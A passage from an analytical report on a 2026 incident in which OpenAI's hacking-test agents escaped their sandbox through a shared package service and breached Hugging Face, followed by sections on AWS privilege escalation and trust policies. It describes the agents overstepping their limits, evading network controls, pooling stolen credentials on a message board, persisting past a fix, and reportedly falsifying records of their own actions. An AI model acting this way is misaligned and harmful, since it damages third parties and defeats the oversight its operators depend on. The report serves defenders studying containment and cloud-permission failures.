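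Delinea counts the list as one of five things that stopped the agents, which seems generous. The list worked on the one path it covered, but it was meant to keep outsiders away from the metadata service, and the agents reached that service within the same campaign, so it did not survive in the sense used here. Delinea considers blocking the workers' access to the metadata service the single most useful change in the whole chain, and Hugging Face has since made that change for all its workloads.

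### One read returned 136 keys

The worker's settings held cloud keys as well as the database password. The agents obtained them through the file-reading flaw before they had run any code of their own. Delinea concludes that any flaw that lets an outsider read a program's files exposes at least every credential the program keeps there. A company can reduce the number of credentials in those files in advance, even if it can't predict the flaw.

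The larger loss came on the evening of 11 July, when the agents used full control of a machine and new credentials from the cluster to read a production object that held 136 keys. Hugging Face wrote that "everything that follows, on this day and the next, descends from" this read.

Two earlier decisions made it possible. A supporting storage component had permission to start programs anywhere in the cluster, and no other rule blocked programs that requested control of the underlying machine. trackr.live considers the excessive permission the most damaging defect in the incident. An attacker who takes over such a component doesn't have to defeat the access rules, because they already allow what the attacker wants to do.

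Encrypting the stored keys made no difference. Encryption protects them if someone steals a disk, but the cluster decrypts an object for any identity that its rules allow to read it, and by then the agents had such an identity.

One of the 136 keys was a credential for an internal broker, a service that connected staff and software to Hugging Face's clusters. Hugging Face had used the same credential for many clusters and given it full administrator rights on each. The agents had administrator access to two clusters within one second of using it, and most of the others were set up the same way. If each cluster had had its own credential, the agents would have had to find each one.

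The agents also took a signing key that Hugging Face's systems used to prove that identity tokens were genuine. A stolen token stops working when it expires, but someone with the signing key can keep making new tokens, and services that trust the key will accept their signatures. Hugging Face replaced the key. However, trackr.live notes that a replacement takes full effect only once every service has stopped trusting the old key, and that some services keep a copy for hours.

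### Credentials that worked from anywhere

Hugging Face's machines run in known places, but the agents used a machine's stolen temporary credentials from addresses at two outside hosting companies. The logs recorded those addresses, but at the time no control checked them before granting access. The section on network conditions covers how well such checks work in general.

The second important key in the object of 136 keys was for the company's VPN, a private network that outside computers can join over the internet. Hugging Face had issued the key for automated software testing, so it also gave access to the internal networks used for testing. The agents used it to enrol devices 181 times, mostly from a rented environment at another company that they had broken into earlier.

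OpenAI reports that its agents also used the VPN key to get around the network restrictions on Hugging Face's code repositories, and downloaded four private ones. Those restrictions, like the one on the main database, relied on where a connection came from. The repository restrictions failed because a single stolen key could add an outside computer to the internal network. A limit on how many devices a key could enrol, or from where, would have interfered with this step even if no one had recognised the attacker.

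The agents obtained some credentials without breaking in. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on the company's site, checked that the accounts had write permission, and posted the credentials to the message board. Delinea reports that the agents also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services.

### Where the accounts differ

The two companies give different accounts of the code-testing pipeline, the automated system that builds and tests changes to Hugging Face's software. Control of the pipeline could have let the agents alter software that other people rely on. Delinea says execution policies blocked the compromise the agents were aiming for. According to trackr.live, the agents also had permission to write to some repositories and used it, but none of their changes shipped.

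The agents got further in OpenAI's version. They changed a private repository, opened a draft proposal and triggered the pipeline, which ran code that sent a signal to an outside address. The proposal was closed without a merge, a release or a production deployment. Both versions could be true if the policies protected the pipeline's build scripts but still let it run tests on proposed code. The released software was not tampered with in either version. If OpenAI's account is right, the claim that the control blocked everything is too strong.

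Other differences concern how much access the agents obtained:

| Question | Hugging Face's timeline, as others report it | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How far did administrator access extend? | Two clusters within a second, and most of the others that shared the credential | Administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster, and a privileged program in another |
| What did the forged identity tokens open? | Only the agents' own private datasets | A 731 MB private file in a user's account |
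| How many machines or workers did the agents control? | Eleven machines | Code running on 41 workers, and full control of at least one machine |

The last row may describe the same events, since one machine can run several workers. The first two rows are harder to reconcile. OpenAI had its agents' transcripts and Hugging Face had the traces the agents left behind, so each company could see things the other could not. Greenblatt says some agents also falsified records of their own actions.

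No outside body has settled these questions. METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts, but their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, not the effectiveness of safeguards or the extent of the compromise. The public evidence about which controls held therefore comes from the two companies that ran them. Hugging Face's account is more credible because it admits several embarrassing mistakes, but outsiders still can't check the refusals it reports.

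### OpenAI's firewall and the shared package service

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct route to the internet. Many tasks needed software packages, so OpenAI ran a shared service that fetched them from outside and passed them to the sandboxes. The service used JFrog's Artifactory.

On 9 July an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound rules blocked it. The agent then got out by exploiting the package service, which had internet access. A rule that blocks one program from the internet is much less effective if that program can direct another one that has access.

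The agents had been using the service in unintended ways for weeks. On 12 May, one of them left a note there asking for a missing file. It needed no software flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential that let them write to the service. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. On 26 June, they obtained administrator rights over the service.

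The agents' activity overloaded the service on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaws it knew about. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but agents reached a public website at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the service came back online. By later that day, they had built a new message board using a different method.

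*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls the incident an ordinary isolation failure. OpenAI isolated the agents but let them all reach a shared component with network access, a mistake security engineers have known about for decades. Delinea similarly says that a human attacker could have exploited the same excessive permissions at Hugging Face.

That argument is right about the design errors, but the agents' persistence also mattered. Hugging Face, quoted in Fortune, argues that agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster. In the second escape from OpenAI's sandbox, for example, the company had closed one route, which might have held off a human tester for the rest of an engagement, and the agents found another in under two days. Agents that could share discoveries also had less to relearn, because one could post a stolen credential for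 hundreds of others to use.

### Alerts that came before the damage

On 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI staff that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

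The report gives no reason for that advice. A plausible reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so staff could easily mistake a real escape for the exercise. An OpenAI team had already seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The 5 July alert, which came after the outage, led to the rebuild, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message board's significance at the time.

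OpenAI reports no further alert until 19 July, by which time the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days. That day, agents in OpenAI's own research systems gained access much faster than staff reacted:

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool reports unusual identity-related requests from roles belonging to the package service |
| 14:43 | Agents have stolen further credentials and use them to read 956 secrets |
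| 15:59 | Agents take full control of a machine that runs the package service |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The alert held because it fired early enough to prevent most of what followed, but the response took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. The 956 secrets included credentials for sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents interfered with the sensors, but an attacker with such credentials might be able to weaken the next alert.

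When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it didn't know who was behind it, and OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies the discovery of these credentials as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

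Hugging Face's detection also partly worked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts its security signals, and that a combination of several signals revealed the attack. But the system rated the alert too low and did not call the on-call team. Hugging Face admits that it lost precious time as a result. The agents first read a worker's secrets at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July and had administrator access to two clusters by 22:43, about 18 hours later. A prompt call that day might have come before the worst of the attack, but Delinea doesn't say when the system connected the signals.

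Once Hugging Face's staff understood the attack, they identified the vulnerable software and cut the agents off on 13 July. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that detection took about three days, while Delinea says the agents' whole stay lasted two and a half days. Delinea argues that access rules limited the damage while detection was slow, and that detection then ended the attack. This fits the evidence from Hugging Face, although the access rules had also allowed a lot.

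Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack logs, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

### What each company changed

Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines and wiped one core cluster as a precaution. According to Mexico Business News, the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure in total. It replaced VPN keys, cloud keys, database passwords and signing keys, including those on clusters the agents never entered. Delinea attributes much of this work to long-lived, shared credentials, because a company that uses them can't prove what an intruder did not reach.

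Several of Hugging Face's changes address the failures directly. It shut down the broker with the shared administrator credential and is building a replacement. It also tightened the rules on which programs may start in its clusters and gave more workloads their own identities. It has committed to further restricting which networks credentials work from, and to adding tools that flag a token used from an unexpected place. Serious alerts now trigger a call to someone within minutes, seven days a week.

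OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and removed the package service from this research environment. Removing the service is a stronger remedy than the early July patch, which left a shared service with a network connection in place. OpenAI also shut down the research model responsible and put its copies in restricted storage. JFrog fixed the flaws in its product. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counts eight flaws credited to OpenAI in the release notes.

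For the longer term, OpenAI is putting risky workloads behind two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. Extra controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. An agent that escapes the first layer still has to defeat the second if the two are independent, but if both depend on the same administrator credentials, one theft could undo both, as happened with the broker credential across Hugging Face's clusters.

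The new rule for alerts may matter as much as the firewalls. When an automated monitor reports something serious, OpenAI's teams now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. Under this rule, staff would have needed a reason to let the 27 June run continue, rather than a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a mechanism that would end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

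The monitor reads the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for. Its staff had also already received one early warning and decided to let the run continue.

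## Do least-privilege policies hold when permissions can be combined?

*Least privilege* means giving an identity only the permissions its work requires. At Hugging Face, one excessive permission on a storage component helped the agents reach 136 keys, although nobody had given that component administrator rights.

### How a small permission becomes a large one

Most permissions do only what they appear to do, such as letting someone read a folder of invoices. A few also let their holder obtain other permissions.

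Some permissions let their holder gain others. The most obvious is the right to change access policies, because its holder may be able to write one that grants them more access. The right to assign a role to a service is less obvious. Companies use it every day to give newly rented machines their permissions, but whoever controls such a machine can use the role's permissions as well as their own. The right to alter code has a similar effect, because a program runs under its own identity and whoever rewrites the program decides what that identity does. Some identities can also reset another user's credentials or add themselves to a group with broader access.

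In *TAC* (2023, rewritten in 2026), Hu and Khurshid set out to find every AWS permission that can be used to gain other permissions. They reviewed more than 14,000 operations and sorted the ways of gaining permissions into five classes. They condensed these into 219 templates, each listing the operations that can pass permissions from one type of entity to another. Of these templates, 149 belong to a class they call delegation, in which an identity gets a service to change the permissions of something else. A reviewer could easily miss these because the operation's name may not mention policies or identities.

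A company can't ban such permissions outright, because somebody has to create roles and deploy code. How dangerous they are also depends on the rest of the account. *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (Datadog Security Labs, 2025) gives the example of an identity that may alter the code of small programs that AWS runs on demand. If the account contains no such programs, the permission is useless. If the programs have no role, an attacker who alters one gains no new permissions. If nothing runs the altered program, the new code has no effect. The same permission can therefore be harmless in one account and equivalent to administrator access in another. A harmless permission can also become dangerous later, when a colleague deploys a program with a powerful role.

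### Who can act as whom

Security researchers often draw an account as a graph in which each identity is a point. A link runs from one identity to another if the first can act as the second, for example by running code under it or resetting its password, or if the first can give itself all of the second's permissions. Privilege escalation is then a path along these links.

Let Reach(u) be the set of identities that someone starting from u can get to, including u itself. With Allowed(v) as the set of actions that the decision procedure permits identity v, the starting identity's real power is:

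**Power(u) = the union of Allowed(v) for every v in Reach(u)**

An ordinary permissions review checks what each identity is directly allowed to do, but an attacker who obtains that identity's credentials can combine its permissions to gain others. Using a permission can also create new routes to further access, so a program that calculates what an attacker can reach has to repeat the calculation until the result stops changing.

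Suppose a company has four identities:

- A belongs to a junior developer, who may update the code of a program that shrinks pictures. The program runs as B.
- B may start the jobs that produce a nightly report, and gives each job the role C.
- C may edit the reporting team's access policies, one of which applies to C itself.
- D is the company's administrator.

Each of the three grants has an ordinary purpose, and a manager might well approve any one of them on its own. Together they make the path A → B → C → D. Someone with the developer's credentials can rewrite the picture program, use it to start a job as C, and have that job rewrite C's policy to allow everything D may do.

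The company now removes the link from B to C by giving the nightly jobs a new role that can only read report data. The table compares this repair with one that instead removes the last link by taking away C's right to edit policies. It shows which other identities an attacker can reach from each starting point.

| Start | All links in place | Without B → C | Without C → D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | B | B, C |
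| B | C, D | none | C |
| C | D | D | none |

Removing either the middle or the last link keeps the developer's credentials from leading to D, but removing the last one protects D from all three identities. Removing the middle link leaves anyone who obtains C by other means one step from full control, though it better protects whatever else C can reach.

Either repair may fail if there is a second route. If the developer could also update the code of the report jobs, which run as C, cutting B → C would not stop the developer from acting as C. Zealot found a similar detour when it was denied read access to a dataset on Google Cloud. By Menger's theorem, the smallest number of links that must be cut to separate A from D equals the largest number of routes between them that share no link.

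Real chains can be shorter than this one. According to Hu and Khurshid, the attacker who breached the bank Capital One in 2019 started from a machine's role, used it to assume a second role with access to stored files, and stole the data of more than 100 million customers.

### Why the size of an account matters

With n identities there are n(n − 1) possible links, because any identity might be able to act as any other, and B may be able to act as C even if C can't act as B. A company with 200 identities has 200 × 199 = 39,800 possible links to check. It also has about 1.55 billion possible three-link chains through four different identities, too many for anyone to review by hand.

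Once a computer knows which links exist, it can start from A and follow each link at most once, without listing the chains. Hu and Khurshid's program took under 40 seconds on the larger of two real configurations, which had 251 entities and 27,939 connections.

Establishing which links exist is harder, because each depends on several policies and on what is running in the account. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026), which introduces a free mapping tool, points out that a permission in AWS is not a property of one identity. The company's paid mapping product, described in *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026), evaluates identity, resource and trust policies together with permissions boundaries, SCPs and RCPs, and shows the result as paths.

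The account's owner has an advantage over an agent because the owner can read every policy and compute the whole permission graph before anyone breaks in, while an agent with one stolen identity has to discover the links from inside. But the owner only gets this advantage if they do this analysis and repeat it whenever the account changes.

### From 21 methods to 65 paths

The first widely used catalogue of AWS privilege escalation methods was Rhino Security Labs' *AWS IAM Privilege Escalation*, from 2018. It listed 21 methods, partly drawn from earlier research at the security company CyberArk, and came with a scanner to detect them. Gerben Kleijn later tried all 21 and sorted them into five rough categories in Bishop Fox's *Escalator to the Cloud*.

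By 2021, a public set of practice exercises covered 31 privilege-escalation paths. Four open-source tools tested against it each detected between 14 and 22 of them. Datadog Security Labs published a catalogue of 65 paths in December 2025, and 27 of those paths (42%) were not detected by any of the open-source tools it evaluated. It has since released more than 100 practice environments, most of them for privilege escalation.

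Many of the additions to the list apply a familiar pattern, such as passing a role to something that runs code, to a service that did not exist in 2018. Datadog Security Labs also counts some variants separately, because a tool may detect one and miss another. The growth therefore doesn't mean that AWS's decision engine has become less reliable. The list will probably keep growing as long as AWS adds services.

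Scanners vary widely in how much of the list they cover. haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026) compared five of them in April. Cloud-audit found 53 of the 57 paths, Prowler 37, Cloudsplaining 20, PMapper 19 and CloudFox 4. Three scanners together found all 57. Cloud-audit and the comparison share an author, and 25 of the paths came from cloud-audit's own catalogue. On the other 32, which came from an independent source, Prowler found 31 and cloud-audit 28.

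A company that runs one scanner and fixes everything it reports may still have open paths, including documented ones. A scanner that works from a fixed list also has no entry for undocumented variants. An agent could plausibly find one by analogy with a known variant, although none of the catalogues tests this.

### Following a chain instead of matching a list

Other tools work out how each action would change the account and look for a sequence that reaches a target. *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) uses model checking, which explores every state a simplified model of the account can reach. It either returns a list of steps leading to the target or proves that no such list exists in the model.

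In Shevrin and Margalit's example, a company wants its second department's administrator role to manage that department's other roles without increasing its own permissions, so a policy explicitly denies it any change to itself. A separate policy reserves some classified files for the first department. The administrator can still create a new role, give it broad powers and use it to remove the restriction on the files, because the explicit denial covers only the original role. Their program detected attacks of up to five steps, in accounts with hundreds of resources, in under a minute.

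Hu and Khurshid compared their program, TAC, with three existing tools on configurations that all contained a way to escalate privileges. The table shows the share of those configurations that each tool missed.

| Tool | 500 synthetic cases | 31 public exercises | 2 real configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | 100% |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | 100% |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | 100% |
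| TAC, full access | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TAC, partial access | 27% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros call for some caution because Hu and Khurshid used a language model to generate the synthetic cases, partly from the same AWS documentation and earlier research they used for TAC's templates. Every case contained an escalation, so the test could not reveal false alarms. There were also only two real configurations. Still, those two produced the most interesting result in the table, because all three established tools missed their paths of five or more steps, which were as long as the one AISI's agent found.

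### What a partial view reveals

The last row of the table comes from *grey-box* testing, in which the tester sees only part of the configuration. Hu and Khurshid designed it for customers who don't want to give an outside auditor all their policies. The customer discloses some identities, with the names removed, and the program queries whether a particular identity has a particular permission. The customer can answer yes or no, or decline. A model trained on 2,000 other cases selects each query based on the answers so far.

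On the synthetic cases, TAC missed 57% of escalations with a limit of ten questions and 27% with a limit of 100, which is about 1.2% of the 8,448 possible questions. When it succeeded, it needed 19 questions on average. Choosing questions at random missed more than 93% of escalations even with a limit of 100. For the two real configurations, 60 questions were enough.

So a tester can find most escalation paths from a small part of a configuration, provided it asks about the right part. This makes it less likely that an intruder will be stopped just because it can't read all the policies. But the intruder may still have a harder time than the tester, because it has to find the facts with whatever permissions it has, whereas in the experiment a simulated customer answered the tester's questions truthfully.

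Nguyen and colleagues studied a different limit on what a tester sees. Most tools examine one set of credentials at a time, so they find only what that set has permission to list. One identity may be able to list roles while another can read their policies. Their tool, SkyEye, combines the results from multiple identities and follows roles that lead to further roles. Some escalations appear only in the combined view, because they require permissions that no single identity has but two have together. In the notation above, the power of two stolen identities can exceed the union of their separate powers.

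The SkyEye paper tests the tool against six published tools in 22 scenarios. The researchers chose the scenarios and their weights themselves, so the scores are weak evidence of how SkyEye would rank in an independent test. Regardless of the scores, a company that reviews each identity separately will underestimate what a group of agents can do when they share credentials, as the Hugging Face agents did by posting stolen credentials for one another to use.

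### How common are excessive permissions?

The figure security companies quote most often is that 99% of cloud identities have excessive permissions. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* almost certainly repeats this figure from 2022, so it is not evidence about cloud accounts today. The report attributes the figure to an analysis of more than 680,000 identities, and Security Boulevard's *Palo Alto Networks Report Reveals Cloud Security Challenges* (2022) gives the same percentage and number of identities, drawn from 18,000 accounts at 200 organisations.

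Unit 42 counts a permission as excessive if nobody has used it for 60 days. That includes the right to restore a backup at any company that hasn't needed to restore one in that time. Microsoft's 2023 *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that identities used only 1% of the permissions they had, but this has the same weakness. Neither figure measures how many of the unused permissions could help an attacker gain further access.

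In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) compared the permissions of 789 applications with what their code appeared to need. The applications came from public code repositories and were built from small on-demand programs on AWS. Of these, 47.7% had more permissions than they appeared to need. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. The average was 683 because a few developers had used *wildcards*, symbols that stand for every action in a service or in all of AWS. Seven applications could perform any action on any resource in the account.

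Much of the excess in permissions came from programs sharing a policy. In 699 applications, every program had the same one. One of these applications manages a task list with five programs, each of which needs only one permission. All five had the same six permissions, so a flaw in the program that displays tasks would also let an intruder delete them.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta found that 93 applications had permissions in the escalation class, but only 19 needed them. They give the 93 as 18.8% of applications, but 93 out of 789 is 11.8%. They sorted permissions into classes by keyword, which is a rough method, and the public code they studied may not resemble what companies run in production.

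Other recent figures come from companies that sell cloud security. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* found that 18% of organisations had roles that AWS's AI services could assume and that carried seriously excessive permissions. Datadog's 2024 data, reported in Digitalisation World's *46% of organisations are using unmanaged users with long-lived credentials*, showed sensitive permissions on more than 18% of AWS machines and 33% of Google Cloud machines.

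Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), published in November, gives no newer rate of this kind, but reports that the median number of serious software vulnerabilities in a cloud service rose from 4 to 16 between February and November 2026. Each vulnerability could let an intruder run code with the permissions of the program that contains it, so the permissions of ordinary programs matter more than they did a year ago.

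### What AWS can prove about a policy

AWS uses a system called Zelkova to offer customers mathematical proofs about their policies. Zelkova translates a policy into logical formulas and passes them to solvers, programs that search for values that make a formula true or prove that none exist. AWS contrasts this with its policy simulator, which tests individual requests. Zelkova's analysis covers every possible request, including ones nobody has thought to test.

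Customers use it through IAM Access Analyzer. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the checks do not rely on matching known patterns or reading access logs. They can determine whether an edited policy allows anything the old version did not, whether a policy allows particular actions the customer lists, and whether a resource's policy could allow public access to it.

The first of these shows how the method works. Let old(r) mean that the old policy allows request r, and new(r) that the edited one does. Zelkova looks for a request that satisfies:

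**new(r) ∧ ¬old(r)**

If the solver finds a request that the edited policy allows and the original didn't, the edit has added access. If it proves that no such request exists, the edit has added none, whatever names, addresses or dates a request might contain. A human reviewer can't give that assurance about a long policy full of wildcards and exceptions. But AWS acknowledges that in rare cases the analyser can't fully determine what a statement grants.

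Each proof covers only the policy that the solver checks. In the lettered example, AWS could correctly prove that A's policy doesn't allow A to edit access policies. A would still reach D, because the request that edits the policy comes from C, which has its own policy. The first link depends on what B's program does after A rewrites it, and no access policy describes that. By the final step, C has replaced its policy, so a proof about the earlier version no longer applies. The check for public access is even narrower because, according to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, it needs no information about the account.

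Shevrin and Margalit's model covers more of the chain because it includes identities, their policies and the effects of many actions. A proof from the model means that no sequence of modelled actions reaches the target. The model leaves out some actions, undiscovered escalation methods, and anything outside IAM, such as a password in a file. It also ignores firewalls, so some of the attacks it finds may be impossible in practice.

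Proofs about single policies can still break chains if the customer checks for the right permissions. The customer can list the permissions known to allow escalation and have AWS check every new policy against the list before it takes effect. Only the few roles that deploy software or manage access would be exempt. In the example, this would have stopped the grant to C and probably the other two grants. The check misses any escalation permission that isn't on the list, which is the same problem the catalogues have.

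### Is least privilege attainable?

Yeboah-Duako and Datta conclude that managing permissions by hand has systematically failed for the kind of application they studied. Their data support this, and there are reasons to expect the same elsewhere. *CloudLens* (2024) describes how policies drift away from least privilege as organisations change. Changes can also come from outside the company, as in December 2021, when AWS mistakenly added the right to read stored files to a ready-made policy for its own support service. Even an account with no unnecessary permissions contains some identities that need to change permissions to do their work.

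Defenders need to break the paths that combined permissions create, which they can do without limiting every identity to the exact minimum permissions it needs. Two existing controls are suited to this.

One is the permissions boundary. A company that lets a team create its own roles can require every new role to have a boundary that excludes permission to manage access. In Shevrin and Margalit's example, the second department's administrator could still have created a role, but the role could not have removed the restriction on the classified files. The company also has to deny changes to the boundary, because it fails if the identity under it can remove or replace it. haitmg.pl lists four ways to do this. Like the contractor's boundary earlier, a boundary on the developer's identity A would not limit code running as B, so identities near the end of a path need boundaries most.

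The other control is removing unused access. An AWS analyser continuously looks for permissions that roles and users have but don't use, and *IAM Access Analyzer Update* describes added guidance on removing them. This works best on leftover permissions, such as access for a feature the company never built. It won't remove a dangerous permission that a deployment system uses every day.

Many administrators avoid trimming permissions because it can break software. Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested this by running 31 functions, the small programs in their case studies, before and after reducing their permissions. On real AWS, they report that 21 behaved the same, of which 15 worked both times and six failed both times. Nine of the remaining ten could not run there for unrelated reasons. In a local imitation of AWS, 23 worked both times. Across both environments, they found only one function that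 broke because of the trimming, and AWS refused every removed permission that they tried to use. The sample is small, but the results don't support the idea that large cuts usually stop software from working.

The evidence supports a weaker form of the argument for boundaries and for trimming permissions. Removing permissions that applications don't need would take escalation-class permissions away from 74 of the 93 applications that had them, or about 80%. A path needs all its links, so removing most links can remove nearly all paths. If each link in a three-link path had an independent 20% chance of surviving a clean-up, the path would have a 0.8% chance of surviving.

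By the same arithmetic, in an account with 100 separate paths of that kind, the chance that at least one survives the clean-up would be about 55%. The remaining links are also unlikely to be random, because they belong to the systems that deploy software and manage access, where many paths meet. Nobody has published a count of the paths in real company accounts before and after such a clean-up, so the claim that it removes most paths is only a reasonable inference.

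Least privilege therefore works well against an intruder who gives up after a few refusals, but less well against an agent that tries every combination of permissions it can find. Companies can strengthen it by treating any identity that can change permissions, grant powerful roles or rewrite privileged code as an administrator, even if it isn't labelled as one. They should keep these identities few and protect them as carefully as administrator credentials.

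## Do trust policies keep one identity from acting as another?

Most identities that deploy code or manage access are roles, and a role has no password to steal. An attacker can use a role by assuming it or by obtaining credentials that AWS has already issued for it, and the trust policy controls only the first route.

### Who can take on a role

To take on a role, a caller sends a request to AWS's Security Token Service, which checks it against the role's trust policy and, if the policy allows it, returns temporary credentials. AWS doesn't check the trust policy again when those credentials are used, so tightening the policy after a theft can block new sessions but doesn't end existing ones.

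The caller may be a user or another role. Within one account, a trust policy that names a user is enough to let that user assume the role. If it names the whole account, the user's identity policy must also allow the request. A caller from another account always needs permission from both policies. When a company's trust policy names a vendor's whole account, the vendor's administrators decide which of their staff and programs can use the role.

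Cloud services also take on roles for the programs they run, since a small on-demand program has no way to sign in itself. AWS does the same for the AI agents it hosts. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role*, a guide to a detection rule, explains that once a customer attaches a role to such an agent, all code running inside the agent acts as that role. An intruder who gets code running there has the role's permissions without having to satisfy the trust policy.

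The remaining callers are systems outside AWS, such as GitHub, where companies store code and run automated jobs that build and test it. GitHub can issue each job a signed token that lists the repository and branch the job belongs to. AWS verifies the signature, compares the token's contents with the trust policy and exchanges the token for temporary credentials. Engineers call this *federation*. Microsoft's *Amazon Web Services Federation* describes exchanging a certificate, rather than a token, for an AWS role. Either way, the company doesn't have to store a permanent AWS key on the outside system.

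### The confused deputy

A trust policy can name the right caller and still let in the wrong party if the caller is acting for someone else. The programmer Norm Hardy named this the *confused deputy* problem in 1988, after an incident with a compiler, a program that turns source code into software. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a directory that also contained the computer company's billing records. A user asked it to write output to a file and gave the billing file's name. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the bills.

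The cloud version usually involves a vendor. Suppose a company hires a vendor to monitor its cloud spending. The company creates a role that the vendor's AWS account may take on, and the vendor has the same arrangement with thousands of other customers. One of them then enters this company's role in the vendor's settings page as if it were their own. The vendor takes on the role, as the trust policy allows, and shows the company's data to the wrong customer, even though nobody has stolen a credential and AWS has applied every policy correctly.

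The standard remedy is an *external identifier*. The vendor assigns each customer c a unique identifier x(c) and sends it whenever it acts for that customer. The company's trust policy requires its own:

**Allowed = (caller is the vendor) ∧ (identifier sent = x(company))**

When the other customer gives the vendor the company's role, the vendor sends the other customer's identifier and AWS refuses the request. The vendor supplies the identifier and an agent can't influence it, so persistence doesn't help the agent and the identifier doesn't have to be secret.

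The identifier has to come from the vendor, because if customers can choose their own, one of them can copy another's. It also doesn't help once an attacker has taken over the vendor, whose systems hold every customer's identifier and can send any of them. From then on, only the role's permissions limit the damage.

AWS's own services are also deputies, because each acts for every AWS customer. The remedy is a *source condition*, which restricts a role to requests that the service makes for a particular account or resource. Trend Micro's *Cross service confused deputy prevention for AgentCore* tells customers to put both an account condition and a resource condition in the trust policy of any role for AgentCore, AWS's platform for AI agents, and treats a role without them as unprotected. The account condition blocks requests that start with other customers. The resource condition also separates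 a customer's own agents, so the service can't take on the payroll agent's role for the agent that answers parking questions.

### Matching an outside identity exactly

With federation, the protection depends on how specifically the trust policy limits which tokens it accepts. GitHub signs all its customers' tokens the same way, so a valid signature proves only that the job ran on GitHub.

| What the trust policy accepts | Who can obtain the role |
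|---|---|
| Any token from the platform | Anyone with an account there |
| Any owner whose name begins with the company's name | The company, and anyone who registers a longer name that begins the same way |
| Any of the company's repositories | Anyone who can run a job in any of them |
| One repository and one branch | Anyone who can run a job on that branch |

The first two rows are misconfigurations, and an agent that can open accounts on the platform could test for them with little effort. The last row is as strict as this kind of match can be, but the platform still decides who may change the branch. According to OpenAI's account of the July incident, its agents changed a private Hugging Face repository and triggered the pipeline through a draft proposal. If a pipeline like that could assume an AWS role, a trust policy that matched only the repository might let the agents' job assume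 it. A policy that also required the main branch should refuse a job that ran on an unmerged proposal.

Exact matching also works only if nobody but the platform can sign tokens. The agents at Hugging Face stole a signing key, and someone with such a key can sign a token that names whatever repository and branch the policy requires.

### How often are the conditions missing?

The few measurements available are not very recent. In 2020 the security company Praetorian examined 90 vendors that ask customers for an AWS role and found that 37% had not implemented the external identifier correctly. In its 2024 survey of cloud accounts, Datadog found that only 2% of the roles for such vendors did not require an external identifier.

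These figures differ partly because Praetorian counted vendors, whatever their size, while Datadog counted roles, many of which probably belong to a few large vendors that ask for the identifier during set-up. Vendors also had four years to improve. But a role that requires an identifier can still be open to a confused deputy attack if the vendor lets customers choose the identifier, so 2% is more likely to be too low than too high.

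If each role independently had a 2% chance of lacking the identifier, a company with 20 vendors would have a 33% chance of at least one unprotected role. Datadog also found that 10% of vendor integrations had permissions broad enough to read all the data in an account or take over the account. The second figure matters more to a customer worried about a break-in at a vendor, because the identifier wouldn't help in that case.

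Public evidence on federation is mostly individual cases. In 2023 Datadog Security Labs found a role belonging to the UK's Government Digital Service that any GitHub user could have assumed. This case shows that the mistake is easy to make, even for a competent organisation, but not how common it is.

### Default roles that reached every agent

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore runs AWS customers' AI agents, such as a chatbot that answers questions about orders. In 2026, three security companies published findings about it, and in each case an attacker gets in through the customer's own agent.

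In April, Unit 42 described the roles that AWS's starter toolkit created. The toolkit lets a developer launch an agent with one command and sets up the agent's memory, a store for its software and a role. Each agent got its own role, but the permissions in each role covered the whole account. An attacker who took over one agent could read and alter every other agent's conversations, and download any agent's software and unrelated programs kept in the same store.

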